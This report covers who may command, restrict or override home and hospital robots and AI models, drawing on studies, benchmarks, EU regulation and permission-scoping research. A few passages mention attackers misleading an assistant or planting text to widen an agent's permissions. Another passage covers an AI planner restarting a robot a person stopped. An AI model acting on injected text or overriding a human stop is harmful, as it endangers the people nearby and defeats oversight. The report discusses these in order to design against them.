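The overlap rule works only if the assistant can identify who made the request. Selora Homes' *RBAC Selora AI and MCP*, a development plan for a home assistant, describes a product that can't. It gives every command the same level of permission, so it blocks "open locks" for everybody. In effect, each member of the household gets the rights of the least trusted one. That is the right default when the system can't tell an adult from a child, but it also prevents an adult whose arms are full from having the assistant unlock the door.

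Selora Homes plans to give each person a role, from read-only to full access, and to enforce the roles on its own system because a malicious user could bypass limits in the app. It lists three open questions: how to identify each person, whether a role can be set separately for each device, room or capability, and what an unidentified person may do.

Voice control has often let people bypass such limits. Zeng and Roesner's participants could get around the controls in their app by speaking to an Amazon Echo. One mother relied on the Echo so that her mother-in-law could operate the house without installing anything, but she also wanted it to recognise voices so that limits would apply to her youngest son. Google now offers voice and face matching in its Home app, and advises households with more than six members to set up voice matching first for people who need specific controls, such as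 children and guests.

Recognition will still make mistakes. If it mistakes the 16-year-old for an adult in one of every hundred requests, and the 16-year-old makes two adults-only requests a day, it will wrongly approve about seven a year. This hardly matters for music, but requests involving the door or the shopping account should require an adult's confirmation on an unlocked phone or a keypad.

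If the assistant cannot recognise a speaker at all, it should treat them as an unknown guest, who may stop or limit what it does but not expand it. An adult with a sore throat might then have to use a phone to approve an order, but could still stop the robot by voice. A strong practical argument for this asymmetry is that the most urgent override never depends on recognising the speaker.

A phone's location also doesn't prove that its owner is there. In Zeng and Roesner's system, the app used small Bluetooth beacons to detect which room a phone was in. If an adult goes out and leaves their phone in the kitchen, a child there will appear to be supervised.

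### Four ways to settle a disagreement

**A single owner** is the easiest arrangement to understand, and it often arises by accident because whoever installs the system controls it. In Zeng and Roesner's study, one woman gave her husband the "child" role after he had accidentally connected some devices several times. This is a practical fix in a friendly home, but it also took away his say over who could use what. In a hostile home, one partner could use the same setting to do the other serious harm.

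**Equal administrators** avoid that imbalance. Google Home has two levels, Admin and Member. Admins control all devices, settings and people. Members get basic controls, including live camera views, and an Admin can give them two more permissions. "Activity" covers the history of cameras, locks and people's presence, and "Settings" gives full control of devices and automations. Accounts for children under 13, or under their country's age limit, start as Members with both permissions off.

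The Settings permission covers every device in the home, including future ones, so a Member who received it for the thermostat could also gain control of a robot added later. None of the levels separates permission to stop a device from permission to give it more tasks.

Equal Admins can also remove each other, so in a serious dispute whoever acts first keeps control. The person removed gets a notice but loses access to the devices, and in some cases removal permanently deletes video history. When someone leaves, those who stay lose access to any locks, alarms, thermostats and cameras that person set up.

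*KRATOS* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) presents a system based on **priorities with negotiation**, built for Samsung's SmartThings home platform. It ranks owners at 0, other adults at 1, guests at 2 and children at 3, with lower numbers taking precedence. Nobody can give a new user a higher rank than their own, and temporary accounts expire automatically.

Kratos treats two wishes as a *soft conflict* if they overlap and a *hard conflict* if they don't. Suppose Alice wants the thermostat between 60 and 70°F and Bob wants 65 to 75. If they have equal rank, Kratos sets the shared range, 65 to 70. If Bob wants 75 to 80 instead, Kratos proposes 67 to 75, roughly the average of their limits. If they don't both accept, it asks someone of higher rank to decide. If Alice outranks Bob, Kratos uses her range.

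Sikder and colleagues asked 43 smart-home users, in 14 groups, to choose roles and write rules for shared devices. Their software, Kratos, resolved the conflicts in all 219 sets of rules listed in the results, with average times of 0.2 to 1.2 seconds depending on the scenario. It also detected all 50 staged violations, such as a low-ranking user adding someone with a higher rank. These results show that the software followed its own rules, but not that people found the outcomes fair. The researchers left a usability study in real homes for future work.

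The method also works better for a thermostat than for a robot, because there is no midpoint between opening the front door and leaving it shut. A single ranking for the whole house could also let a visiting uncle overrule the 16-year-old about the teenager's own bedroom, because Kratos's standard roles rank guests above children.

**Control tied to presence or rooms** was one of the options Zeng and Roesner tested in real homes. Their phone app for SmartThings offered four ways to limit access:

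- by a person's role
- by location, so that a guest could use a device only from inside the house
- by supervision, so that a child could use it only with an authorized person nearby
- on request, with a message asking someone else to approve

Between October 2018 and January 2019, seven households near Seattle, with 19 active participants, used the app for about a month.

Most of the households tried the restrictions for a few days and then switched to the loosest settings. Only one household, a group of roommates, kept any restrictions. They let each person control the lights in their own bedroom, and nobody tried to break the rule. The most common reason for dropping restrictions was trust. Some people wanted to turn off forgotten lights from elsewhere, didn't consider lights sensitive enough to restrict, or found the settings too complicated. One mother wanted her nanny to control devices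 only from inside the house but never got around to adding her, so the nanny had no access through the app.

The study didn't include abusive households, and its volunteers were probably more cooperative and keener on technology than most people. They mainly had lights and sensors, and none had a robot. They might be stricter about a robot arm that can open the door, and some wanted to limit guests' and children's access to cameras. Still, the study is a reason to avoid any design that protects people only after they configure it. The right to stop the robot should take effect on the first day, without any setup.

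For the example household, a mixture of rules would probably work best. Each person decides what the robot may do with their own belongings and in their own bedroom, except in an emergency. The adults have equal say over shared rooms, the door and the money. Either adult can narrow a standing rule alone, but both must agree to widen one or to remove either adult. If they disagree about the door, the robot may not open it. For heating, Kratos's shared range is a sensible choice, because less heat isn't always safer.

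### How robots respond to conflicting people

Even when the limits are clear, the robot's planner has to choose among the actions they allow. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how well models do this. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) contains 8,707 household scenes in which several reasonable actions serve different values. In one, a woman is crying in a hallway where someone has spilled water, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. The researchers gave ten vision-language models used in robotics a computer-generated picture, some background and a list of possible actions. When free to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and several gave privacy low priority.

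The researchers then told each model which value to put first. When that value matched the model's own preference, the model chose a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell to between 13.4% and 24.6%, while picking at random would have scored about 20%. So an instruction to put privacy first would barely affect a model that preferred something else.

Further training on part of the dataset helped a great deal, raising one model with 2 billion parameters from 18% to 78% on the conflicting cases. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so stronger ones may follow such instructions better. The instructions also named abstract values, whereas a household would more likely give a concrete order, such as "don't go into the bathroom".

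LUDIUS tests stronger models in simulated homes where the residents react to what the robot does. It has 750 scored episodes. In one, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is, and then Arthur asks for the notebook. To pass, the robot must leave it alone, explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as letting Arthur read it there. In another, one resident wants the living room cooler, but a second resident, who has a cold, has asked for no air conditioning. The robot could offer to cool the first resident's own room.

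Every leading model did worst on the 100 episodes that focused on several people at once. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, passing 77% of them, compared with 83.5% across the whole benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 71%, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, passed 30%. Negotiation was also among the models' weakest skills in the ordinary household episodes.

These scores suggest that current models can often mediate between two people but are not reliable enough to decide what either is entitled to. A planner could suggest cooling another room, while a separate program decides whether Arthur may have Margaret's notebook. LUDIUS also gives the model the speaker's identity and scores each episode against one accepted outcome. In a real home, the robot would have to recognise the speaker, and the residents might disagree about what a good answer is.

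### People with little say over the settings

A right to stop the robot protects people less if they are afraid to use it. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies, about smart cameras and speakers. All were concerned about cameras in their employers' homes, and one had found cameras in her own bedroom. Several felt they could not refuse a job with intrusive monitoring because they might lose their income, visa or future placements, so their consent was largely nominal.

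The workers also worried about how employers would use the records, and some feared that an employer might judge them by how quickly they responded when a camera detected crying. A robot's record of overrides could cause the same problem if an employer reads it as a list of times the babysitter interfered. The household needs to know that somebody stopped the robot, and where and when, but the record doesn't need to name the person.

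One nanny found a former worker's data still stored on the family's smart speaker and wondered what it would keep about her. The babysitter's account, voice profile and recordings should therefore have an end date from the start. But some workers valued cameras because the footage could support their side in a dispute, so a worker should be able to ask for a copy before the household deletes it.

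The interviews can't measure how common these experiences are, and the researchers didn't interview employers or inspect the devices. But a robot with a camera that can follow a nanny from room to room would plausibly make the problem worse. Before a worker's first shift, the family should tell them where the robot goes and what it records. The family should also keep the robot out of any room where the worker sleeps or changes.

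Tenants have a related problem when the landlord owns the equipment. Zeng and Roesner cite earlier research in which residents didn't know that cameras were sending automatic notifications to their landlord. Owning a robot or a lock shouldn't give someone the right to watch the people who live with it. During a tenancy, the tenant should be the administrator, and the landlord should have no access to video or activity records.

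Abuse by a partner is the hardest case, because the abuser may be a legitimate administrator. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) describes spying on a partner as the most common form of domestic abuse through technology. Abusers often have access to shared accounts and to the partner's phone, and research on the misuse of home devices finds a heavy emphasis on audio and video. Zeng and Roesner note that abusers have also harassed people by operating devices remotely and making it look automatic. A home robot has wheels and an arm as well as a camera and microphone, so a record of who gave each command matters even more.

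Someone with access can also do harm by changing what the assistant tells people. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas et al., 2025) showed 176 people videos of a family healthcare robot that gave a different medication time from the one the user remembered. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's. When the robot explained where its information came from, 35% thought the most likely reason for the mismatch was that somebody else had changed the information, compared with under 5% without an explanation. But the explanation had no significant effect on which time people chose. The participants were online and imagined themselves as the user, so real patients might be more careful. Changes to a person's medication schedule should still need that person's confirmation, or a carer's if the person can't give it.

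If both adults must agree before either loses access, neither can lock the other out, but an abuser can also block a victim who needs to revoke the abuser's access quickly. Zeng and Roesner leave this problem open, since the administrator controls that protect children can also give an abuser power over a victim.

One partial solution is to let any adult who is at home switch off all remote viewing and control for everyone, including administrators, for a week at a time. This would end remote harassment through the robot, and because the switch revokes no one's key, an abuser could not use it to lock a partner out. It offers little protection against someone in the same house, and an abuser who learns who used it might retaliate. The app should therefore show only that the robot is offline.

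## Who may override the assistant in a workplace

Workers' say over a robot comes from their job and usually ends with their shift, whereas people in a home have a say because they live there. The employer also has a legal duty to keep workers safe, including the many who share corridors with a robot they didn't choose and don't control.

Suppose a hospital has a wheeled robot that carries medicines in locked drawers from the pharmacy to the wards. Its assistant takes requests from staff, plans the trips, calls lifts and opens automatic doors. At least six kinds of people need some rights over it:

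| Role | May do alone | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Task owner, such as the nurse expecting a delivery | Redirect or cancel that delivery | Change other people's deliveries |
| Shift supervisor | Reorder and reassign deliveries | Lift a safety suspension |
| Safety officer | Suspend the robot or close an area to it | Send it on errands or open its drawers |
| Maintenance technician | Take local control, open covers and test movements | Open the medicine drawers |
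| Remote support | Read diagnostics and stop the robot | Record a ward or change safety limits |
| Nearby worker | Stop the robot, and restart it after checking around it | Redirect it or open its drawers |

This division of roles is a proposal, and in a small clinic one person may hold several of them. A senior role doesn't automatically include all the rights of the roles below it. A hospital director, for example, has no more reason than a visitor to open the medicine drawer.

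The most important roles to separate are the shift supervisor and the safety officer. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US workplace safety agency's manual for its inspectors, lists time pressure as a source of robot accidents. People in a hurry to resume work skip steps and overlook where their colleagues are standing. A supervisor with twelve late deliveries is under that pressure, so someone else should decide when a suspended robot is safe to use.

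### Stopping and restarting

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets design rules for machines sold in the EU. With few exceptions, a machine must have an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly, and that works in every operating mode. If the stop is a button with no login, anyone within reach, including a patient's visitor, is in practice allowed to stop the machine.

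A mobile robot needs emergency stop buttons on several sides, because someone pinned against a wall by its front may be unable to reach a button at the back. Even with these buttons, the Machinery Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. The robot must rely mainly on its own detection of people to avoid injuring them.

Under the same regulation, releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, but only allow somebody to restart it with a separate, deliberate action. Two accidents in the OSHA manual show why this matters. In one, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. In the other, somebody accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand.

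An AI planner may also restart a stopped robot because it concludes that the stop was a mistake. The Machinery Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without a person if this creates no hazard. A delivery robot needs that permission to continue after waiting for a passing bed. The hospital should limit this permission to pauses that the robot began itself. If a person pressed the stop button, only a person should restart the robot, and the planner should have no command for doing so.

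The person restarting the robot should be beside it. The regulation requires that whoever starts a machine can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them time to get away or prevent the start.

A humanoid may fall over when an emergency stop cuts its power, and the fall could injure the person who pressed the button. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines the robots it covers partly by this risk of falling. The Machinery Regulation requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks and allows it to trigger "safeguard movements", so a humanoid could kneel before its motors switch off. It should also have a light that shows when the power is off, because a humanoid that is standing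 still with its power on can move again at any moment.

### Local control during maintenance

While a technician has a hand inside the robot, no one else should be able to control it, except to stop it. The Machinery Regulation requires that when a machine has more than one control position, using one blocks the others, apart from stop controls. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, lists "single-point-of-control" among its safety functions. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, from the robotics industry association A3, explains why. A person programming a robot arm stands within its reach while the motors are on, and their main protection is that only the handheld controller can move it. The OSHA manual adds a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second during this work.

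On an AI-controlled robot, the planner, the delivery schedule and the remote support desk are also control positions. So is the maker's update server, because an update could restart the robot or change its speed. When the technician switches to maintenance mode, the motor controller should reject movement commands and updates from all of these. This check should run on the robot itself so that the technician's safety doesn't depend on the hospital's Wi-Fi.

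The US *lockout/tagout* rule provides stronger protection without software. Under the rule, a technician who services a machine cuts its power and fastens a personal lock to the switch. Normally only the person who attached the lock may remove it, so a shift supervisor can't overrule the technician and restart the robot. OSHA names missing or improper lockout as a possible cause of both accidents described above. For faults that appear only when the motors are running, the technician has to rely on manual mode and low speed instead.

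Digital access needs an end time as well. Kolhe suggests that credentials for physical operations last between 5 and 60 minutes, expire when the maintenance window closes, and name both the responsible person and the software agent acting for them. These limits keep forgotten accounts from staying active, but a credential's expiry must not return control to the planner while the technician is still reaching inside. The robot should stay stopped until the technician hands back control.

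Remote support needs the same care because it gives a supplier access. Kolhe cites the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, in which intruders entered through a supplier and factory workers stayed home for five weeks. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the support connection closed until someone on site opens it to deal with a particular fault.

The Machinery Regulation also limits a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. These actions must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must perform its safety functions even when it is commanded remotely to move, so a supervisor cannot make it run into a person.

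A machine that needs this supervisory function must not operate while the function is inactive. The regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch continuously, but a hospital that runs its robot overnight probably needs someone on duty who can respond to its alerts.

### Which standards cover which robots

Robot safety standards divide machines by how they move and where they work. Besides the two ISO documents above, mobile robots may fall under ISO's (2023) standard for driverless industrial trucks or its *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision of a 2014 standard.

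| Standard | Robots covered | Setting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots, mainly arms | Workplaces that exclude the public | Third edition, February 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots | Industrial sites | 2023 edition |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and professional use | Outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition; replacement at final draft in June 2026 |
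| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots | Industrial sites that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The last standard is meant to cover robots that two existing standards leave out. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that must actively keep their balance. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Factories that use humanoids before mid-2028 will therefore probably have no finished standard written for these robots.

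None of these standards fits the hospital robot neatly. Patients and visitors use the same corridors, which rules out the standards for sites closed to the public. ISO 13482 covers professional service robots but not medical applications. A robot that only carries medicines between rooms is probably a service robot, but one that hands a dose to a patient may well count as medical. The draft for self-balancing robots wouldn't apply to a humanoid on the ward either, and ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 instead. All four are safety standards, so the hospital would still have to decide who may redirect a delivery.

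### What EU law requires, and when

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Besides the rules on stopping and remote control, it has requirements for machines whose behaviour can change through learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must also tell its operators clearly what it is about to do and why. A porter who only shares the corridor may not count as an operator, so the hospital should have the robot signal its turns and stops to everyone.

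The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system it classes as high-risk can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely. The Act also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

A recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these duties and removed most of them from AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The main dates are now:

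- **20 January 2027:** the Machinery Regulation applies.
- **2 December 2027:** the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems used for listed purposes, including some employment decisions and the monitoring of workers.
- **2 August 2028:** the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date.

Public hospitals may have longer to comply for some systems. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

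The machinery amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules. The list includes human oversight but not the employer's duty to inform workers. A hospital might therefore have to let staff override a robot's AI but have no duty under the AI Act to tell them beforehand that the robot is coming. Other laws partly fill this gap. For example, EU workplace safety law already requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology.

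It is also unclear whether the new AI requirements will cover the planner. They will apply to high-risk AI that is itself machinery or serves as a "safety component" of a machine. The European Union now says that software meant only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function, but a component still qualifies if its failure endangers people. A planner that only picks the next ward may fall outside the definition if a separate system reliably stops the robot before it hits anyone. If the planner can also set the robot's speed near patients, it is much harder to argue that its failure would not endanger people.

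Employers must already support AI literacy among staff who operate or use AI systems, but under the amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### One delivery, four kinds of authority

A hospital robot is taking an antibiotic to a patient on Ward 4 when a nurse on Ward 6 redirects it because the patient has just moved there. The robot should agree if the patient's record shows the move and the robot already has permission to enter Ward 6, since the nurse is changing only where an approved medicine goes. If the record still shows Ward 4, the robot should return to the pharmacy or wait for someone to correct the record, because redirecting a delivery is an easy way to steal drugs.

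A hospital porter pushing a bed presses a robot's stop button. The robot brakes and keeps its drawers locked, and stopping it doesn't give the porter the right to open them. But the robot is blocking the corridor, so the porter must also be able to release its wheels and push it aside by hand. Without that right, a safe stop could delay a patient on the way to surgery. Once the bed has passed, the porter checks the area around the robot and presses the start button.

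A doctor then discovers that the patient is allergic to the antibiotic and prescribes another. The nurse can refuse the delivery immediately, since refusing only restricts what the robot does. Neither the nurse nor the assistant may substitute a different drug, even if the robot is carrying one for someone else. The assistant can pass the request to the pharmacy, but a pharmacist must approve the new medicine before the robot carries it. The pharmacist may decide what goes in the drawer but may not steer the robot through Ward 6.

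On the return trip a wheel motor fails outside a patient's room. Remote support can read the error codes, the motor temperature, the battery level and the robot's position on a map. It receives no camera images, which protects the patients but limits how much it can help. Under the Machinery Regulation, a supervisor who can't see the area may not start or move the robot remotely. Support can tell the porter which lever to pull, but the porter has to do the physical work.

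If the hospital wants remote support to drive the robot out of the way, the nurse in charge could open a live view for ten minutes, with recording switched off on the robot. Showing patients as plain silhouettes would hide faces and wounds but still let the remote driver see where people are. Blacking patients out completely would make driving unsafe. The robot can't stop a support employee from filming the screen, so the support contract has to forbid it, and the hospital should record who opened each session.

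### When a second approval helps

Requiring two people to agree makes sense when an action could do serious harm and can wait. In the hospital, this applies to letting the robot into the children's ward, switching off its detection of people for a test, and releasing stored video. The AI Act requires it only for high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

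Maintenance provides an older example. When several technicians in the US work on the same machine, each attaches a personal lock, and the machine stays off until the last lock is removed. Everyone who could be hurt by a restart has to consent to it. Getting everyone's consent can take a while, but a delivery robot can usually stay off that long.

For urgent actions, waiting can do more harm than a wrong approval. Suppose a nurse and a pharmacist each answer requests within five minutes 90% of the time. If their delays are independent, both answer in time for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of requests. Requiring both approvals therefore nearly doubles the share of late requests, from 10% to 19%. The actual share may be higher at night, because one emergency can occupy both of them.

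A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes. If the nearest dose is in the robot's drawer, one nurse should be able to open it alone, while the system alerts the pharmacist and schedules a review. Hospitals often call this "break-glass" access. It is easy to abuse if nobody carries out the reviews. It also fails if the robot is stuck in a lift, so keeping emergency medicines on the ward is safer than relying on any permission system.

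A second approval is also worth little when the second person can't judge the request. A pharmacist can judge whether a dose is right but not whether a corridor is clear. The hospital should choose approvers who can notice different mistakes, even if that means asking a porter rather than a manager.

### Cameras that pass every workstation

A delivery robot that passes a nurses' station 30 times a day could record who was there each time. A manager could use those images to log staff breaks without installing any new cameras, even if staff had accepted the robot's cameras only for steering.

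Individual consent is a weak protection here, as it was for the domestic workers whom He, Lei and colleagues interviewed. Hospital staff may be in a better position because they often have unions and more secure contracts, but a porter who objects to the robot still has to share a corridor with it.

The AI Act gives workers more protection against monitoring than against the robot itself. It classifies software that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk because of that purpose, and the exemption for machinery doesn't remove the duties that come with this classification. From 2 December 2027, a hospital must tell affected staff and their representatives before it uses such software on robot video. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Data protection law already applies to the video.

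Safety records do not justify monitoring staff. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year and logs of certain software changes for five years. Under the regulation, these records serve "exclusively" to prove to the authorities that the machine meets the rules. They give a hospital no reason to keep video of the nurses' station or to count how often each porter presses the stop button. If porters expect a manager to treat their stops as lost time, some will hesitate to press the button when they should.

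Workers' representatives can do much more if the employer needs their agreement than if it only has to inform them. Representatives who are only informed can object, but the employer can go ahead anyway. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can therefore negotiate limits before the robot starts work, when changing the design is still fairly cheap.

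Representatives can also influence the standards, at least in principle. ISO says trade unions were among the groups that could take part in drafting the 2025 industrial robot standard. That opportunity gives them less power than a vote on how a particular employer uses a camera, and many unions may lack the time or technical staff to participate.

A useful agreement for the hospital would limit the images to navigation and accident investigation, set a date for deleting them and forbid using them to discipline workers. The safety officer and a workers' representative could each hold one of the two keys needed to open stored video. After an accident, they could view the relevant footage together, and a porter wrongly blamed for a collision could ask them to do so.

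The agreement must also cover software updates, since an update could switch on face recognition months after the staff accepted the cameras. The Machinery Regulation helps only a little, because it requires a machine to be able to identify its safety software at any time but doesn't cover a recognition program with no safety role. The hospital should require the maker to announce every change to what the cameras record or recognise, and to leave the new function off until the representatives have agreed to it.

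## Granting rights for one task at a time

Suppose the robot in the example household needs access to the front door for five minutes per grocery delivery, or ten minutes a week for two deliveries. A *standing right*, which lasts until somebody withdraws it, covers all 168 hours of the week. Limiting it to between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. still leaves 84 hours. Outside the ten minutes of deliveries, the family gains nothing from the right, but anyone who misleads the assistant can use it.

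The alternative is a *grant* for one task, which records what the assistant may do, on what, where, until when and on whose authority. For a delivery, for example, the grant starts when the delivery is due and ends when the robot has locked the door again. An attacker could still strike during those ten minutes, but would have to know when they are.

Standing rights remain common in software assistants. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, which run on the user's computer and need access to the user's files, account credentials and keys to other services. People already let them control smart-home devices and trade shares. In all four agents that its researchers tested, the code that limits file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code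 could also defeat the limits on file access.

Companies usually assign access rights by role because reissuing an accountant's access for every invoice would take too long. Software can reissue rights in milliseconds, and expert opinion is moving towards granting them by task. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety, and more than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed to the consensus report. Under their version of least privilege, an agent holds only the capabilities that its current task and context require, and these change as the task does. The agent needs explicit authorization for any further access and can't inherit it from broad permissions set at the start. The contributors acknowledge that no regulation yet enforces this.

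### A test on 600 office tasks

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much task-based rights gain over rights by role. The test used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email. An agent received a permission only if three layers all allowed it:

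1. A *role ceiling* sets the most that an agent in each department may ever hold.
2. A *classifier*, a small language model, reads the task description before work starts and predicts which permissions the task needs.
3. *Prohibitions* rule out risky combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and sending web requests.

Noyan gave each permission one to three points for risk, so an agent with all 15 carried 31 points. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, which left just under five points per task.

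That result looks better than it is, because an agent with no permissions would score 100%. In the same test, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and an average of at least 90% of granted permissions to be necessary. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but gave 42% of tasks at least one they didn't need. The small classifier granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of tasks at the same setting.

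At a failure rate of 23%, the example household would have about one interrupted delivery every two weeks, which might leave frozen food on the counter. The real failure rate could well be higher, because "take in the shopping" gives a classifier little information.

Some of the errors came from overly broad permissions, which a better classifier can't fix. Permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the unnecessary risk because it covered harmless and sensitive records alike. A household would have the same problem if a single permission to open cupboards covered both the pantry and the medicine cabinet.

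The prohibitions added nothing while the classifier was working. Without it, they reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the data department, agents lost web access because they also held the right to read uploaded files, although none of the 28 blocked tasks needed both. A rule against using the two together would have allowed all 28. For a home robot, it therefore makes more sense to forbid sending kitchen video to the maker than to forbid holding both camera and internet rights.

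Noyan's results apply only to software agents, and they cover only the permissions those agents would receive, because no agent carried out the tasks. All 600 tasks were legitimate. An attacker who can plant text in a task description could cause the classifier to grant too many permissions, but Noyan leaves testing this to later work.

### Permitting effects instead of tools

An assistant with permission to send external email can send a thank-you note, but it can also send out the entire customer list. In November 2026, Wei and Xiong proposed Agentic Access Control (AGAC), a model in which a grant lists permitted effects instead of tools. Each effect specifies an action, the thing it affects and, where relevant, a recipient and an amount. For example, a grant could allow the assistant to spend up to $30 at the usual supermarket, instead of giving it general use of the shopping account.

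AGAC has five parts:

- **Grant:** the effects that the task may have. A person or organisation issues it before work starts, and nothing the assistant reads later can add to it.
- **Plan:** the effects that the assistant's chosen way of doing the task would have.
- **Delegation:** the rights that the assistant may pass to other agents.
- **Flow:** the places where information may go. Labels stay with the data, so a summary of private receipts remains as private as the receipts.
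- **State:** what is left of the grant after the assistant has spent money or used up a right, or after somebody has withdrawn it.

Before any tool runs, a component outside the planner looks up a signed list of every effect that this use of the tool could have. The tool may run only if

*possible effects ⊆ permitted effects*

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. If a tool has no list, the component refuses to run it. It also refuses if the list is too vague. Suppose a grant allows one message to one adult, but the messaging service can only certify that its tool "may send a message to anyone". The assistant then can't send even the permitted message.

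Listing permitted effects works better for locks and payments than for a robot's arm. A complete list for a grasping skill would include dropping the object and knocking over nearby items, but no family would list a broken jar as a permitted effect. A household could instead define the arm's permitted effects by object and destination, and handle breakage with separate limits on speed and force. Wei and Xiong include robots in their argument, but their worked example is an expense report.

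### Why passing on a right may only shrink it

The assistant may hand part of the grocery errand to a separate shopping agent. If the assistant can spend only $30 on missing items, but the shopping agent could receive $50 or permission to buy anything, the adults' limit would do little to restrict spending. Anyone who misled the assistant could get around the limit by having it delegate the purchase.

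In AGAC, whoever passes on a right may remove effects or add conditions, but may not do the opposite:

*adult's grant ⊇ assistant's grant ⊇ shopping agent's grant*

Each set of effects lies inside the previous one. To enforce this, each agent receives a digital credential that combines all the conditions into one cryptographic code. The agent can add a condition, but removing one makes the credential invalid. Checking such a chain can be fast. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report that measured about 0.22 milliseconds per link in a related system, cA2A.

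The rule limits each agent separately, so a common ledger still has to stop two agents from each spending the same $30.

### Why a plan can use only what it needs and still need too much

Least privilege usually means comparing the rights a program holds with the rights it uses. That comparison can miss a plan that requires unnecessary rights. In one of Wei and Xiong's examples, an agent can draft a report on the user's computer or send the records to an outside service that does the same work. If the agent chooses the outside service, it needs and uses permission to disclose the records. Its rights are then "exact and still excessive", because drafting the report on the user's computer would have disclosed nothing.

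Something similar could happen when the robot checks for missing eggs. It could compare the bags with the order itself, which might take six permitted effects. Or it could stream video to a remote operator who does the comparison, which would take the same six plus the stream. Wei and Xiong propose measures that separate the two plans:

*share of the grant used = effects used ÷ effects granted*

*over-grant index = effects granted but not needed ÷ all effects granted or needed*

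The "needed" effects are the smallest set with which any adequate plan could finish the task. If the household grants all seven effects and the robot uses them, the first measure is 7 ÷ 7, or 100%, which looks perfect. The second is 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%, because the stream was unnecessary. But both measures count every effect equally, so a live view of the kitchen counts as much as a glance into the refrigerator. Weighting effects with risk points like Noyan's would help.

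An assistant should therefore compare plans before it asks for rights. It should offer the robot's own check first and, if that isn't good enough, ask for the video stream by name and explain what it adds. The narrower plan may be slower or miss more eggs, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the extra privacy.

Wei and Xiong have not measured AGAC in operation, and their proofs assume that the lists of effects are accurate and that every action is checked. They concede that lists for outside services have to come from declarations, code analysis and observed behaviour, and that a wrong list breaks the guarantee without anyone noticing. The guarantee would also fail if the robot could turn a front-door latch without a check. They compared 55 recent systems with the model and found that none covers all five parts and that the state part is covered least. This supports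 their claim of a gap, though they defined the five parts themselves.

### What a robot skill declares before installation

A grant can only list effects that the system can connect to a particular skill. If the family downloads a new skill for unpacking bags, somebody has to know what that skill might do before the robot runs it.

In ECM Contracts, the design by Qin and colleagues, each skill comes with a declaration in six parts:

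1. its inputs and outputs
2. the conditions under which it works
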